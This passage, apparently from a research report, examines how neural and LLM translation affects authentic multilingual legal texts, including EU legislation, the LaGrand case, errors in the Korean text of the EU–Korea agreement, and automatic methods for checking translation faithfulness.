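| EuroLLM-22B, trained on general Parliament texts, then legislation | 63.2 | 92.3 |

Training on legislation made the translations clearly more like the official ones, which is useful because translators must reuse Union law's fixed formulas. A smaller model on the Parliament's own computers would also let staff translate politically sensitive drafts without sending them to an outside company.

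The BLEU scores probably exaggerate the advantage over Claude, though. Claude received no examples, glossary or related legislation to show which of several correct phrases the Parliament prefers. On COMET, the gap was only about one point. The researchers also split the passages at random, so passages from one act could appear in both the training and the test material. They removed near-duplicates, but the trained model could still have learned an act's special terms from translations of its other provisions, which a translator starting on a completely new act would not have.

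Some languages ranked very differently depending on the metric. Maltese ranked second of the 23 languages on BLEU and last on COMET, while Estonian ranked last on BLEU and first on COMET. Irish and Maltese gained the most from the extra training, 19.4 BLEU points each. These gains are promising for languages with little training text, but specialist translators have not yet evaluated the output. The team plans to ask them to evaluate it and to run pilots in the translation service.

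The researchers also removed all passages with web links, because the links led to unrelated translations, which fits what Tang and colleagues found.

Clément-Wilz, de Laforcade and Cennamo (2025), in *Translation in the European Union*, report that since 2019 the lawyer-linguists who translate at the Court of Justice have received neural machine translation suggestions in their translation software, from eTranslation and the commercial service DeepL Pro. When the language of a case is Polish, the Polish translation of the judgment is the authentic version, so a mistaken suggestion that nobody notices before publication can end up in the binding text.

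The Court's AI strategy lists inaccurate information and over-reliance on technology among the risks, and the Court has said that professionals must "remain at the helm of the translation process". Clément-Wilz and colleagues summarize a survey of almost 500 translators at the Union, the United Nations and other international bodies. Most of the translators saw more advantages than disadvantages in neural machine translation, but also a greater risk of lower quality.

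The Council's translation service produced 1.3 million pages in 2022, compared with 2.8 million at the Parliament and 2.6 million at the Commission. The risk of translation errors is particularly high at the Council because national governments negotiate there, and a late, deliberately vague compromise may leave translators little time to translate it accurately.

### Who chooses a new legal term

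Union legislation often regulates things that have no settled name in some of its languages. The translator of the first act on the subject may have to choose a name, and because the translation is authentic, that name becomes part of the national legal language. Somssich, a legal scholar in Budapest, studied this process for terms from data protection, digital markets, AI and the COVID-19 pandemic, mainly in Hungarian. She compared published acts with the Union's terminology database, IATE, and checked some of the terms in eTranslation in August 2024.

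The clearest error was in German. The English phrase "predictive justice" refers to using algorithms to predict how courts will decide cases. IATE gave *vorausschauende Justiz*, in which *Justiz* means the court system, but eTranslation produced *vorausschauende Gerechtigkeit*, in which *Gerechtigkeit* means justice in the sense of fairness. The English word "justice" covers both meanings, so a German translation has to choose between them. Only six documents in the Union's legal database contained the English phrase at the time, so the system had few examples to learn from.

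The Hungarian text of the GDPR, the Union's main data protection law, shows how a chosen term becomes fixed. The English term is "personal data breach", which the Commission's Hungarian proposal translated literally, as most other language versions did. During negotiations in the Council, this became *adatvédelmi incidens* ("data protection incident"). That phrase had earlier been used to translate the American term "privacy incident" in an agreement with the United States, and Hungary had put it into a national law in 2015. National experts probably proposed the change. Because the GDPR applies directly, the new term then spread throughout Hungarian law.

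Somssich thinks that a translation system would probably have kept the literal version, and concedes that this version might have been better because it was closer to the other languages. A system can therefore make a more consistent choice than people do. But the system would have chosen by following common patterns, without considering what Hungarian lawyers already called the concept or whether they would accept a new name.

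Her main concern is that in post-editing, the software chooses a term first and the translator only decides whether to replace it. In traditional translation, the translator looks for a term before writing it down. If the software's term looks plausible, the translator may never consider alternatives. Early policy papers add to this risk, because a system trained on one can repeat its provisional wording in a later regulation. For example, the German version of a 2012 paper used *geografische Sperre* for geo-blocking, but the translators of the 2018 regulation on the subject used *Geoblocking*. A system trained on the 2012 paper might have kept the earlier term.

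Somssich documents no case in which a term that eTranslation introduced ended up in an adopted act. The German error came from her own test, and the geo-blocking example describes what could have happened. The risk is still credible because Commission translators can see eTranslation's suggestions while translating proposals. Lawyer-linguists and national experts can replace a bad term later, as the Council did with the Hungarian one, but they have to notice it among thousands of others.

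Part of her argument is out of date. She writes that neural systems work with a fixed vocabulary and can't deliberately create new words. Current systems build words from smaller pieces, and an LLM can suggest several new terms and explain the advantages of each. This could help a translator who asks for alternatives before choosing. It helps much less if the software inserts one term into a finished sentence, because the translator then has to notice that other terms were possible.

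## Treaties with more than one authentic text

A divergence between the texts of a treaty can be harder to remove than one in a statute, because no legislature has authority over the states that signed it. Either the states agree on a correction, or a tribunal must find one meaning in the differing texts. In the best-known case, the English and French versions of an article had differed since 1920 when a court settled its meaning in 2001.

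### How a treaty names its authentic texts

Under Article 10 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), states make a text authentic by a procedure they agree on or, failing that, by signing or initialling it. Any translation error in the text then becomes part of the treaty. A clause near the end of a treaty usually lists which language versions are authentic. The Vienna Convention's own clause makes its Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish texts equally authentic.

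Article 30.8 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement that 12 countries signed in 2016, makes the English, Spanish and French texts equally authentic, but if they diverge, "the English text shall prevail" (Global Affairs Canada, *Consolidated TPP Text*). The agreement that replaced the TPP in 2018 has the same clause, according to Law Insider's *Authentic Texts*, a collection of contract and treaty clauses.

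| Status of the text | Example | Effect of a translation error in it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the others | The Korean text of the EU–Korea trade agreement | It conflicts with the correct texts, and none of them wins automatically |
| Prevailing | The English text of the TPP | It can override the correct French and Spanish |
| Authentic but not prevailing | The French text of the TPP | The English overrides it |
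| Later official translation | A Japanese government translation of the TPP | It misleads readers but doesn't change the treaty |

Japan signed the TPP although Japanese is not one of its authentic languages. An error in a Japanese translation would leave the treaty unchanged, but officials who drafted a Japanese statute from that translation could carry the error into Japanese law.

It is less clear when a prevailing text applies. If the English text prevails, a tribunal could turn to it as soon as two words seem to differ, or only after trying to reconcile the texts by ordinary interpretation. The International Law Commission noticed this problem in 1966 and left the answer to the intentions of the parties. The choice matters if the mistake is in the English text, because under the second approach a correct French text could still help to reveal it.

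Texts that don't prevail may also get less attention. The TPP's negotiators finished on 5 October 2015, and the countries signed on 4 February 2016 after a legal review, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *Text of the Trans-Pacific Partnership Agreement* (DFAT, 2016). New Zealand's foreign ministry released the French and Spanish texts only two days before the signing and posted rectified versions in April, according to its *Text of the Trans-Pacific Partnership* (MFAT, 2016). The governments may have had the translations earlier, but outside lawyers had almost no time to find mistakes before the texts became authentic.

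### Article 33, paragraph by paragraph

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention covers treaties with several authentic languages. Suppose two states conclude a fisheries treaty with equally authentic English and French texts. The English reads, "A Party that detains a fishing vessel shall release it within ten days after the owner posts a bond." An LLM drafted the French text, which has *trente jours* (thirty days) instead of ten, and nobody noticed the error before the signing.

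Paragraph 1 gives both texts equal authority unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one prevails. The English text therefore doesn't prevail merely because the negotiators wrote it first.

Under paragraph 2, a version in any other language is authentic only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree. A later Spanish translation with the correct deadline could not resolve the conflict between the authentic texts.

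Under paragraph 3, the terms are presumed to have the same meaning in every authentic text. A coast guard lawyer who reads only French can therefore start by assuming that the English text also allows thirty days. The presumption saves lawyers from comparing every version of every clause, but it also means an error can go unnoticed until a ship's owner complains.

Paragraph 4 applies once someone has compared the texts and found a difference. A tribunal first uses the ordinary methods in Articles 31 and 32, which cover the treaty's wording, context and purpose and, if necessary, its drafting history. If every draft had a ten-day deadline, that history might settle the matter. If a difference remains, the tribunal must adopt the meaning that "best reconciles the texts", considering the treaty's object and purpose. A release within ten days complies with both versions and suits a treaty meant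 to free crews quickly, so the tribunal would probably choose ten days.

The same reasoning could produce the wrong answer if the LLM had written *cinq jours* (five days). A release within five days would also comply with both texts and would free crews sooner. The tribunal might then hold the coast guard to a deadline that neither government had agreed to.

A Canadian court applying the shared meaning rule would start from the narrower version. A tribunal applying paragraph 4 doesn't have to, and the result depends more on how it describes the treaty's purpose.

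### *LaGrand*: "ought" and *doivent*

Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, was on death row in Arizona, and the American authorities had not told him of his right to contact the German consulate. Germany sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. On 3 March 1999 the Court issued an order that the United States should take "all measures at its disposal" to prevent the execution until the case was over, but Arizona executed LaGrand the same day.

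Germany argued that the United States had broken a binding order. The United States replied that such orders were not binding, and relied on the English wording of Article 41 of the Court's Statute.

| Part of Article 41 | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| The Court's power | To "indicate" measures | *indiquer* |
| The measures themselves | Those that "ought to be taken" | Those that *doivent être prises* ("must be taken") |
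| The notice to the parties | Notice of "the measures suggested" | *l'indication de ces mesures* |

The United States pointed out that the English text uses "indicate" instead of "order", "ought" instead of "must", and "suggested" instead of "ordered". In its 2001 judgment, the Court considered the French *indiquer* neutral but *doivent* imperative. It mentioned the argument that the English should follow the French because the French was the original in 1920, but it didn't decide the case on that ground. The two texts were equally authentic, and neither the Statute nor the United Nations Charter had a rule for resolving differences between them.

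The Court therefore turned to paragraph 4 of Article 33. The Vienna Convention doesn't apply to treaties as old as the Statute, but the Court held that the paragraph reflected customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. It then considered the Statute's purpose, which is to let the Court settle disputes by binding decisions. The Court could not do so if one side were free to destroy the other's rights before the judgment. It concluded that its orders were binding and that the United States had not complied.

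Part of the divergence arose during drafting. In 1920 the Brazilian jurist Raul Fernandes proposed that the Court be able to "order" measures. A drafting committee replaced "order" with *indiquer* in French and "suggest" in English. A later committee changed "suggest" to "indicate" in the first paragraph to match the French, but left "measures suggested" in the second. About eighty years later, the United States based one of its three arguments on this remaining wording.

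That history also partly supports the American position. Fernandes asked again for *ordonner* ("order"), and the committee refused because the Court could not enforce its decisions. The Court answered that an order can be binding even if nobody can enforce it. That is sound, but the drafters had twice avoided the stronger verb, so the softer English wording may have been closer to their compromise than the Court acknowledged.

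Scholars dispute that Article 33 settles such cases. Martino argues in *Determining Indeterminacy* that the article's presumptions provide "a mere veneer of certainty". *Reconciling Divergent Meanings in the Interpretation of Multilingual Treaties* proposes a three-step method because there is little practical guidance on when to compare the texts or how to reconcile them.

Tribunals don't always follow Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The World Trade Organization's agreements are authentic in English, French and Spanish, and Condon, in *Plurilingual Interpretation in WTO Panel and Appellate Body Reports*, found that WTO practice departs significantly from Article 33. According to *Article 37*, a commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention, courts and tribunals often favour the clearest text or the one in the language they know best. Both habits are risky with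 machine translation. Judges who work in English may never see an error in the Spanish text, and a text may be the clearest only because a translation system removed an ambiguity that the negotiators left on purpose.

### Correction when one side gains from the error

A state can't use a mistranslation to get out of a treaty. Under Article 48 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an error only in the wording doesn't affect the treaty's validity, and the states must correct it through the procedure in Article 79.

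The states that signed or joined the treaty must first agree that the text contains an error. They can then initial a change in the text, exchange documents that set out the correction, or produce a corrected version of the whole treaty. The same procedure applies when the authentic texts don't match.

Many treaties have a depositary, a government or organization that keeps the original. The depositary notifies the states of a proposed correction and sets a deadline for objections. If no state objects by then, the depositary makes the correction. If a state objects, the depositary passes the objection on to the other states, and the text stays as it is.

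In the fisheries example, the state that detains ships benefits from the thirty-day deadline in the French text. It could refuse the correction and insist that the parties had agreed to thirty days. The other state would have to persuade a tribunal otherwise under Article 33, if the treaty gave it access to one.

A state that finds a mistake in a treaty needs the other parties' agreement to correct it. A treaty binds states only because they consented to it, and a state that could correct the text alone could present a change of policy as a correction. Requiring agreement protects against false corrections but leaves some real errors in place, which seems unfair to the state that found the mistake.

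A correction normally applies as if the error had never existed. If the fishing states corrected thirty days to ten, a coast guard that had released a ship on day 25 would turn out to have broken the treaty. The states can avoid this by agreeing that the correction applies only in future.

Parties to a treaty readily agree to correct an error when nobody gains much from it. After the European Union and South Korea signed a trade agreement in October 2010, the depositary found errors in the Italian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Maltese and Polish texts. None of the signatories objected to the corrections, according to the Council of the European Union's *Protokoll über die Berichtigung*. The German version of that document mistakenly gives two dates for the signing, 6 October in the heading and 16 October in the body.

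### The Korean text of the EU–Korea agreement

The Korean text of the same agreement, which is equally authentic, had many more errors. Jung (2011), in *Translation errors in KOREU FTA's 23 versions prompt outcry for correction*, reported that a lawyer had found mismatched limits on the foreign materials a product could contain and still qualify for lower tariffs. The English text allowed 50% for both toys and wax, while the Korean allowed 40% for toys and 20% for wax. A toy with 45% foreign materials would therefore have qualified only under the English text.

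The government had sent the agreement to the National Assembly in October 2010. It withdrew the bill and submitted a corrected text in late February 2011. The lawyer, Song Ki-ho, then found further errors, according to a news story that Brentphone republished as *Translation errors in FTA embarrass trade minister* (2011). The government withdrew the agreement again, and in April the trade minister announced the results of a full review.

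Kim (2011) reported in *Heads may roll for FTA mistranslations* that the ministry had found 207 errors, 187 in translation and 20 in typing. On 4 April, Jack Kim of Reuters gave a figure of 32 newly discovered errors, so the larger total may include some that were already known. Neither figure shows how many of the errors would have changed a rule.

Human translators made these mistakes. The minister blamed a lack of time and said no outside experts had reviewed the text. Bang, Shin and Bae (2011), in *The Korea-EU FTA & Mistranslation*, examined all 207 mistakes and considered other causes, including cultural differences. Those differences might explain a badly chosen legal term, but they can't explain why 50% became 40%. Carelessness under pressure is a more likely cause, and a second person comparing the numbers would probably have noticed the error.

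The minister apologized and promised to discipline those responsible. On 28 April the cabinet also withdrew the bill for a trade agreement with the United States because of translation errors, according to China Daily's *Korea-US FTA bill withdrawn for translation errors* (2011). The affair embarrassed the government and took up months of its time, but it didn't stop the European agreement.

Other disputes also slowed the vote. A parliamentary sub-committee failed to pass the agreement on 15 April after a quarrel between the parties (Kang, *Korea-EU FTA voted down*, 2011). The ruling party won approval in early May, after concessions to farmers that were unrelated to translation, mainly tax relief for those raising livestock (WTO Center, *South Korean Parliament Passes FTA With EU*, 2011). The agreement began to apply on 1 July, as planned.

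South Korea could correct the text fairly easily because the European Union cooperated and the National Assembly had not yet approved it. If Song had found the error in the toy percentage five years later, companies would have paid tariffs based on one figure or the other, and each side would have known which correction would cost it money.

### Canada's duty to seek treaties in both languages

Section 10 of the Official Languages Act requires the Canadian government to take "all possible measures" to have its treaties authenticated in English and French. The duty is stricter for certain agreements with the provinces and territories, where the government must ensure that both versions exist and have equal authority. The difference makes sense because Canada can't force another country to sign a French text. If a country accepts only English and its own language, Canada can still publish a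 French translation, but that translation will not be authentic.

The agreement that replaced the TPP, which Canada has joined, creates a less obvious problem. Its French text is authentic, so Canada can argue that it has met section 10. However, section 13 of the same Act makes the English and French versions of such a treaty equally authoritative, while the treaty gives priority to the English. In a dispute with another country, the English text would prevail, because under the Vienna Convention a state can't use its own law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. A Canadian who had relied on the French text could still raise section 13 in a Canadian court, where the outcome is harder to predict.

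Canadian officials have to find errors early. Global Affairs Canada's *Policy on Tabling of Treaties in Parliament* requires departments to leave the foreign ministry's treaty specialists enough time to verify the texts in all languages before Canada signs. The House of Commons normally receives the treaty only after the signing, at least 21 sitting days before the government takes steps to be bound. If a member then found a mistake in the French text, Parliament couldn't simply amend it, as it could a bill. The government would have to ask the other state for a correction, though it could refuse to ratify until it got one.

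That check matters more for French than for English. In a treaty between Canada and the United States, lawyers on both sides would read the English closely, but the Americans would have little reason to study the French. If a Canadian official used an LLM to draft the French text and reviewed it in a hurry, the American lawyers might not catch an error the official missed.

### Where AI enters treaty work

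Nobody has traced any of the treaty errors described here to AI. The Korean translators finished years before neural machine translation came into wide use. In March 2026 the Council of the European Union circulated a correction of obvious errors in all the language versions of a new agreement with South Korea, the *Agreement on Digital Trade* (2026). An error that appears in every version more likely began in the common draft than in a translation.

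AI can already contribute to authentic treaty texts. The European Commission's translators may use eTranslation's suggestions for international agreements, as they do for legislation. The survey described earlier included United Nations translators, but it covered translation in general, so it doesn't show how they use AI for treaties. In Canada, the rule on professional review of high-impact GCtranslate output should cover treaty texts, because the public will read them.

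Machine translation could help or hurt a foreign ministry as short of time as South Korea's was in 2010. A system that produced the Korean draft in an hour could have left months for outside lawyers to check it, but the ministry could also have responded by setting an earlier signing date.

AI could also weaken the check that two governments provide for each other. If both used the same LLM to compare the texts, it could miss the same error twice, and each government would take the other's approval as confirmation that the texts match.

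Errors can start earlier, while states are still negotiating. Suppose one delegation proposes in Spanish that inspectors *podrán* ("may") board a ship, and the other side's software translates this as "shall". The second delegation accepts what it thinks is a duty to inspect, and its lawyers write "shall" into the English text. Each authentic text would match what its delegation believed it had agreed to. Article 79 would help little, because the two states would first have to agree on which text contained the error.

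## Automatic checks for faithfulness

Translation errors are easiest to correct before a text becomes law, and software can check a long bill in minutes. But metrics such as BLEU and COMET need a reference translation, which a new bill doesn't have, so the software has to compare the source and the translation directly. It also has to point to particular clauses, because a reviser couldn't tell from an overall score which deadline is wrong.

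### Rule checks for numbers, dates, references and terms

A rule check compares details that translation should not change. To check numbers, for example, the software uses fixed patterns to extract every number from the English provision and its French translation. It converts both lists to the same format, so that "ten" matches *dix* and "1,000.50" matches "1 000,50", and reports any number that is on only one list. Checks of dates and cross-references work the same way. For defined terms, the software also needs a list of approved translations.

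A number check would have caught an error in the Korean text of the EU–Korea agreement, which changed the 50% limit on foreign materials in toys to 40%. It would also catch the translation of "an appeal under section 12" as *un appel prévu à l'article 21*.

However, the numbers can match even when the rule has changed. *Dans les dix jours* keeps the ten from "within ten business days" but omits "business". If a statute gives residents ten days and visitors thirty, a translation that swaps the deadlines still contains the same numbers. A check can also flag a correct translation, such as *un an* ("one year") for "twelve months". Duties are harder to check, because a pattern that required *doit* ("must") wherever the English has "shall" would flag the correct *révoque* in the licence clause.

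A check is also limited by the text it receives. In Xuan and Kit's formulas for their Hong Kong system, the citation reviewer receives only the Chinese translation. It can check a citation's format, but only the meaning reviewer, which also receives the English, could detect a reference to the wrong section.

Length is another simple signal. A translation that is much too short has probably lost a sentence, but losing the word "wilfully" hardly changes the length. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a system that checks each part of a long text for omissions and untranslated passages, and can retranslate a part after a warning. Its evaluation measured whether warnings led to the right action, but not how many real omissions the checks would find.

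Simple rules can still catch errors that more advanced software misses. In the 2025 contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. A rule that checked the alphabet would have found these texts immediately. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports how well automatic tools identified the worst translations. For Serbian, the best tool scored 74% on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, while a second human annotator scored 86%.

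### Quality estimation

A quality estimation tool usually works like COMET but without a reference, predicting a person's rating from the source and the translation. Some tools also mark the words that seem wrong. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes one tool of each kind, both built from Google's open model Gemma 3. MetricX-25 produces a score, while GemSpanEval lists each error with its type and severity. GemSpanEval also quotes the words around each error so that a reviser can tell which of two identical words is wrong, for example when a clause contains "may" twice.

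Fluent text can mislead these tools. Lavie and colleagues describe a test set called CoDrift, in which each translation starts faithfully and then continues with fluent but irrelevant text. Popular quality estimation models often gave these translations high scores. Another test set contained pairs of translations that differed only in a person's gender, which the source left open. Every tool in that analysis scored the masculine and feminine versions differently, although neither was more faithful.

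Long provisions can exceed the input limit of an automatic metric. Niklaus and colleagues could not use xCOMET on Swiss court press releases because it accepts at most 512 tokens. A legislature could split a long section into pieces, but this might separate an exception from the duty it limits.

### How many errors the software finds

At WMT25, teams used software to try to find the errors that human annotators had marked in translations of news, short stories, speech and social media posts. The table gives averages over 16 language pairs. Precision is the share of the software's marked text that the annotators had also marked. Recall is the share of the annotators' marked text that the software found, and F1 combines the two.

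| Who marked the errors | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemSpanEval | 27.7% | 10.9% | 13.5% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 21.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| AIP, which uses OpenAI reasoning models | 9.8% | 20.2% | 11.6% |
| A second human annotator (14 pairs) | 47.0% | 48.3% | 47.5% |

Software may be more useful than these figures suggest, because the contest scored tools character by character. A tool that marks the word next to a mistranslation gets no credit, but would still direct a reviser to the right clause. Human annotators also disagreed with each other, and on English to Chinese the second annotator's F1 was only 12.3%.

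GemSpanEval and xCOMET-XXL also had reference translations for most language pairs, which a new bill would not have. The references seem to have made little difference to GemSpanEval. When the organizers averaged its results in a different way, the version without references scored 14.4% and the version with them scored 13.5%.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports better but still modest results for two automatic tools, xCOMET-XXL and GEMBA-MQM, which it compared with people using two different methods of marking errors. The tools covered 36–49% of the errors that people marked with the first method, and 33–44% of those that highly skilled professional translators marked with the second. The annotations from the WMT contests covered only 21% of the errors those professionals found, so some of the apparent false alarms in the contests may be real errors that the annotators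 missed.

None of these figures shows how often software finds a missing "not", an omitted condition or a wrong number. In 14 of the 16 language pairs at WMT25, annotators did not have to record each error's type, so the results can't distinguish a lost negation from a clumsy phrase. Omissions are especially hard to score because a missing word has no characters in the translation. AIP's developers used zero-length marks for omissions, but these marks add nothing to a score that counts characters.

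Researchers are developing more relevant tests. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) measures precision and recall separately for severe errors. *How Small Can You Go?* tests small language models only on English-to-German errors that change the meaning. The 2026 conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists an audit by Maksim Silchenko of how differently quality metrics treat omissions and additions.

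One way to measure detection rates is to put known errors into good translations. *XQ-MEval* (2026) instructs an LLM to delete one phrase containing important information and leave everything else unchanged, or to add information that the original lacks. *Pterodactyl* (2026), an entry in that year's WMT contest, used a cruder method for Northern Sámi, a language with very little training text. Its test set had 1,000 unaltered segments and 1,000 with random changes, such as extra or missing words and wrong punctuation.

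A random extra word often breaks the sentence, so software can detect it without comparing the translation with the source. But translating "shall revoke" as *peut révoquer* ("may revoke") leaves the French grammatical. A useful test for legislation would need planted errors that leave the sentence grammatical, including changed deadlines and missing exceptions.

### Back-translation

Back-translation lets someone who can't read French check a French text. A second system translates the French into English without access to the original, and a person or program compares the two English versions. This can reveal many omissions. In the pest control bill, *toute perte de récoltes* would come back as "any loss of crops", making it obvious that the French had left out the word "livestock".

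Back-translation, which translates the output back into the original language and compares the two versions, can miss an error when both translations make the same mistake. Suppose a statute makes "the actual owner" of a ship liable, meaning the real owner rather than the registered one. A system that confuses "actual" with the similar-looking French word *actuel* would write *le propriétaire actuel*, "the current owner". If the second system makes the same confusion, it turns *actuel* back into "actual". The result matches the original English, although the French could make a different person liable. Using another company's model for the second step reduces this risk, but the two models may have learned from many of the same texts.

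Back-translation can hide a change even when the second system makes no mistake. The English phrase "warehouses and shops open to the public" leaves unclear whether the warehouses must also be open to the public. If a system translates it as *les entrepôts et les boutiques ouvertes au public*, the feminine ending means that only the shops must be. English adjectives have no gender, so the natural translation back into English is the original ambiguous wording.

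Correct translations can also look wrong. *Le ministre révoque la licence* might be translated back into English as "The Minister revokes the licence", which seems to drop the duty. The second system can also mistranslate a correct French clause.

For these reasons, back-translation is better at suggesting which passages to check than at proving that a translation is faithful. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) combines it with other warning signs, such as disagreement between several translations and low scores from an LLM, to choose passages for human review in English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist texts. People check a sample against reference translations to learn how reliable the signs are. A legislature could test the signs in the same way on statutes it has already translated, though results for Pali are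 poor evidence of how many errors the method would find in French.

### Asking both texts the same questions

Software can check whether the same questions have the same answers in both texts, instead of comparing sentences. An LLM writes questions from the English licence clause, such as "Must the Minister revoke the licence?" and "When do the thirty days start?" It then answers each question twice, once from the English alone and once from the French alone, and a program compares the answers. If the French has *suivant la date de l'avis*, the answer to the second question changes from the day the holder receives the notice to the date of the notice.

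The method finds a difference only if a question covers it. Questions based on the English might never cover whether an obstruction has to be wilful, and they are unlikely to cover a condition that exists only in the French. It is therefore better to write some questions from each version.

An LLM may also answer from what statutes usually say rather than from the text it is given. A French clause with the faulty wording *L'inspecteur peut ne pas entrer dans une habitation* lets the inspector choose whether to enter a home. An LLM might still answer that inspectors must stay out, because that rule is much more common. Its answers for the source and the translation would then match, and the check would miss the error.

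There is indirect evidence that translation errors change answers. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined LLM benchmarks translated from English and found that translation errors were consistently associated with lower accuracy, even after accounting for problems in the English originals. But lower average accuracy across a whole benchmark doesn't show that a particular question would reveal a mistranslated deadline.

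### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the source, the translation and instructions to list the errors, usually with a severity for each. This is the most flexible check, because the instructions can cover negations, deadlines or anything else, and the LLM can explain each warning. TransRubric, described in *Hy-MT3* (2026), lists issues along with a score and can work without a reference translation.

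*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a system that makes three passes over each translation and considers a segment error-free only if no error remains after it merges the results. All three passes use the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, so they aren't necessarily independent. If the model misunderstands a legal term, it can miss the same error in every pass.

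The risk is greater when the LLM judge is the model that produced the translation, or a closely related one. A model that links "actual" with *actuel* strongly enough to write the wrong word may well accept it when checking. The best version of Xuan and Kit's Hong Kong system used GPT-4o both to translate and to review, so the model's approval is weaker evidence than approval from an unrelated model.

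LLMs also tend to favour their own output, according to earlier research that Niklaus and colleagues cite. Their own results are mixed. GEMBA-MQM, which ran on GPT-4o, scored GPT-4o slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B overall. On Swiss laws, it ranked OpenAI's o1 above Claude, which the legal experts did not. But it also overrated MADLAD-400, an unrelated translation model, so a preference for related models can't fully explain why its scores were off.

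Training can create a similar bias. Some developers tune their translation systems to score well on a particular metric. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems most likely to have been tuned this way, several metrics in the COMET family agreed more closely with human ratings. They advise against evaluating a system with any metric its developers used to train it.

At WMT25, large LLMs were the best tools for deciding which of two translation systems was better overall. Simpler metrics that used a reference translation ranked highest at comparing translations of the same passage. Checking the translation of a new law is closer to the second task, but there is no reference translation to use.

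Three teams also submitted six LLM systems for correcting translations, but only two of the six raised the average score of the translations they edited. A system told only to correct errors lowered the average slightly. When software finds a possible error in a bill, showing the clause to a person is therefore safer than replacing the wording automatically.

Confidentiality limits the choice of LLM judge, because a court can't send a secret draft judgment to any online service it likes. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which an organization can run on its own computers, can produce scores, marked errors and suggested corrections in one step. The models' scores agreed well with human rankings of translation systems, but that doesn't establish how many errors they would find in a single court judgment.

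### Comparing extracted rules

In the check closest to the legal question, an LLM extracts the parts of the rule from each version: who must or may act, what they must or may do, under which conditions and with which exceptions. A program or a lawyer then compares the parts. The table shows the result for the licence clause and the faulty translation that left out the words about remedying the breach.

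| Part of the rule | English | Faulty French |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The Minister | The Minister |
| Duty or power | Must revoke the licence | Must revoke the licence |
| Condition | The holder breaches a condition | The holder breaches a condition within thirty days after receiving notice |
| Exception | The holder remedies the breach within thirty days after receiving notice | None |

A number check would find no error, because "thirty" appears in both versions. Here the missing exception and the narrower condition are obvious. The method could also reveal where a condition has become an exception, which may change who has to prove it. But English and French often express the same condition with different grammar, so a lawyer would still have to decide which differences matter.

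The extraction can also be wrong. An LLM might add a usual exception that isn't in the text, or treat *révoque* as describing what the Minister does instead of imposing a duty. If the French lacks the exception and the LLM adds it, the two columns match and the error stays hidden. Definitions, tax formulas and sections that amend other acts also don't fit easily into these four parts.

### Why most warnings can be false

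Serious errors are rare in a good translation, so even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a translated body of law has 10,000 segments, 50 of which contain a serious error. A check that finds 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound segments would flag 45 segments with errors and about 500 without.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 45 | 5 | 50 |
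| Sound | About 498 | About 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | About 543 | About 9,457 | 10,000 |

Only about one warning in 12 is correct, but at five minutes per segment, a reviser would need about 45 hours to examine the flagged segments, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. If nobody reads the unflagged segments, five serious errors remain.

Most checkers produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a segment gets a warning. A stricter threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of sound segments would cut false alarms to about 100, but the checker would probably miss more errors. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) plots this trade-off as a curve, with one point for each threshold. The curve shows detection and false-alarm rates but not how rare errors are, so a tool with an excellent curve can still give mostly false warnings.

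Simple accuracy is even more misleading. The checker in the example judges 95% of the segments correctly, while a program that never gave a warning would judge 99.5% correctly. For this reason, WMT26 (2026) uses the Matthews correlation coefficient for a new contest in which software must identify translations that need no further human work. The coefficient is 1 for perfect results and around 0 for guessing, and the checker in the example would score 0.26.

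The contest counts a segment as error-free if people rate it at least 85 out of 100 and mark no errors in it. Style problems count as errors, so a clumsy clause that states the right rule would fail. A legislature would need a different definition, based on whether the translation would change the outcome of any case. Otherwise its revisers could spend much of their time on wording that has no legal effect.

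### When neither version is the source

Automatic faithfulness checks normally treat one text as the source and report any difference as an error in the other. This makes sense when a finished English bill is translated into French, but not when Canadian drafters wrote the two versions together.

If software checked Salembier's park rule with the English "vehicle" as the source, it would report *à moteur* as an addition in the French. With the French as the source, it would report "motor" as an omission from the English. Both reports describe the same difference, and neither shows which version is wrong.

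Software for co-drafted laws should therefore show where the two texts differ without suggesting which one to change. Running a quality estimation tool in both directions could also help, because it might flag a clause in one direction but not the other. False alarms may be more common than with translations, since each drafter writes naturally in their own language and may order a sentence differently.

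After enactment, software should treat every pair of versions this way, even if one began as a translation.

### Tests on binding law

Researchers have tested only some of these methods on binding legal texts.

| Method | Test on legal texts | Did it use binding law? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checks for terms | The European Commission's tool found all 30 errors in the defined terms of one regulation, in six languages | Yes |
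| Quality estimation and related metrics | Niklaus and colleagues compared xCOMET with legal experts | Yes, for Swiss laws |
| LLM judges | Niklaus and colleagues compared GEMBA-MQM and SwiLTra-Judge with legal experts | Yes, for Swiss laws |
| LLM reviewers inside a translation system | Xuan and Kit used them on Hong Kong judgments | The English originals were authentic, but Chinese translations of them have no legal force |
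| Back-translation, question-based checks and comparison of extracted rules | Not part of the Commission, Swiss or Hong Kong tests | No |

The Swiss tests compared rankings of translations, so they don't show how many mistranslated duties or deadlines the software found. SwiLTra-Judge had the official version of each law as a reference, so it might do worse on a new bill that doesn't have one yet.

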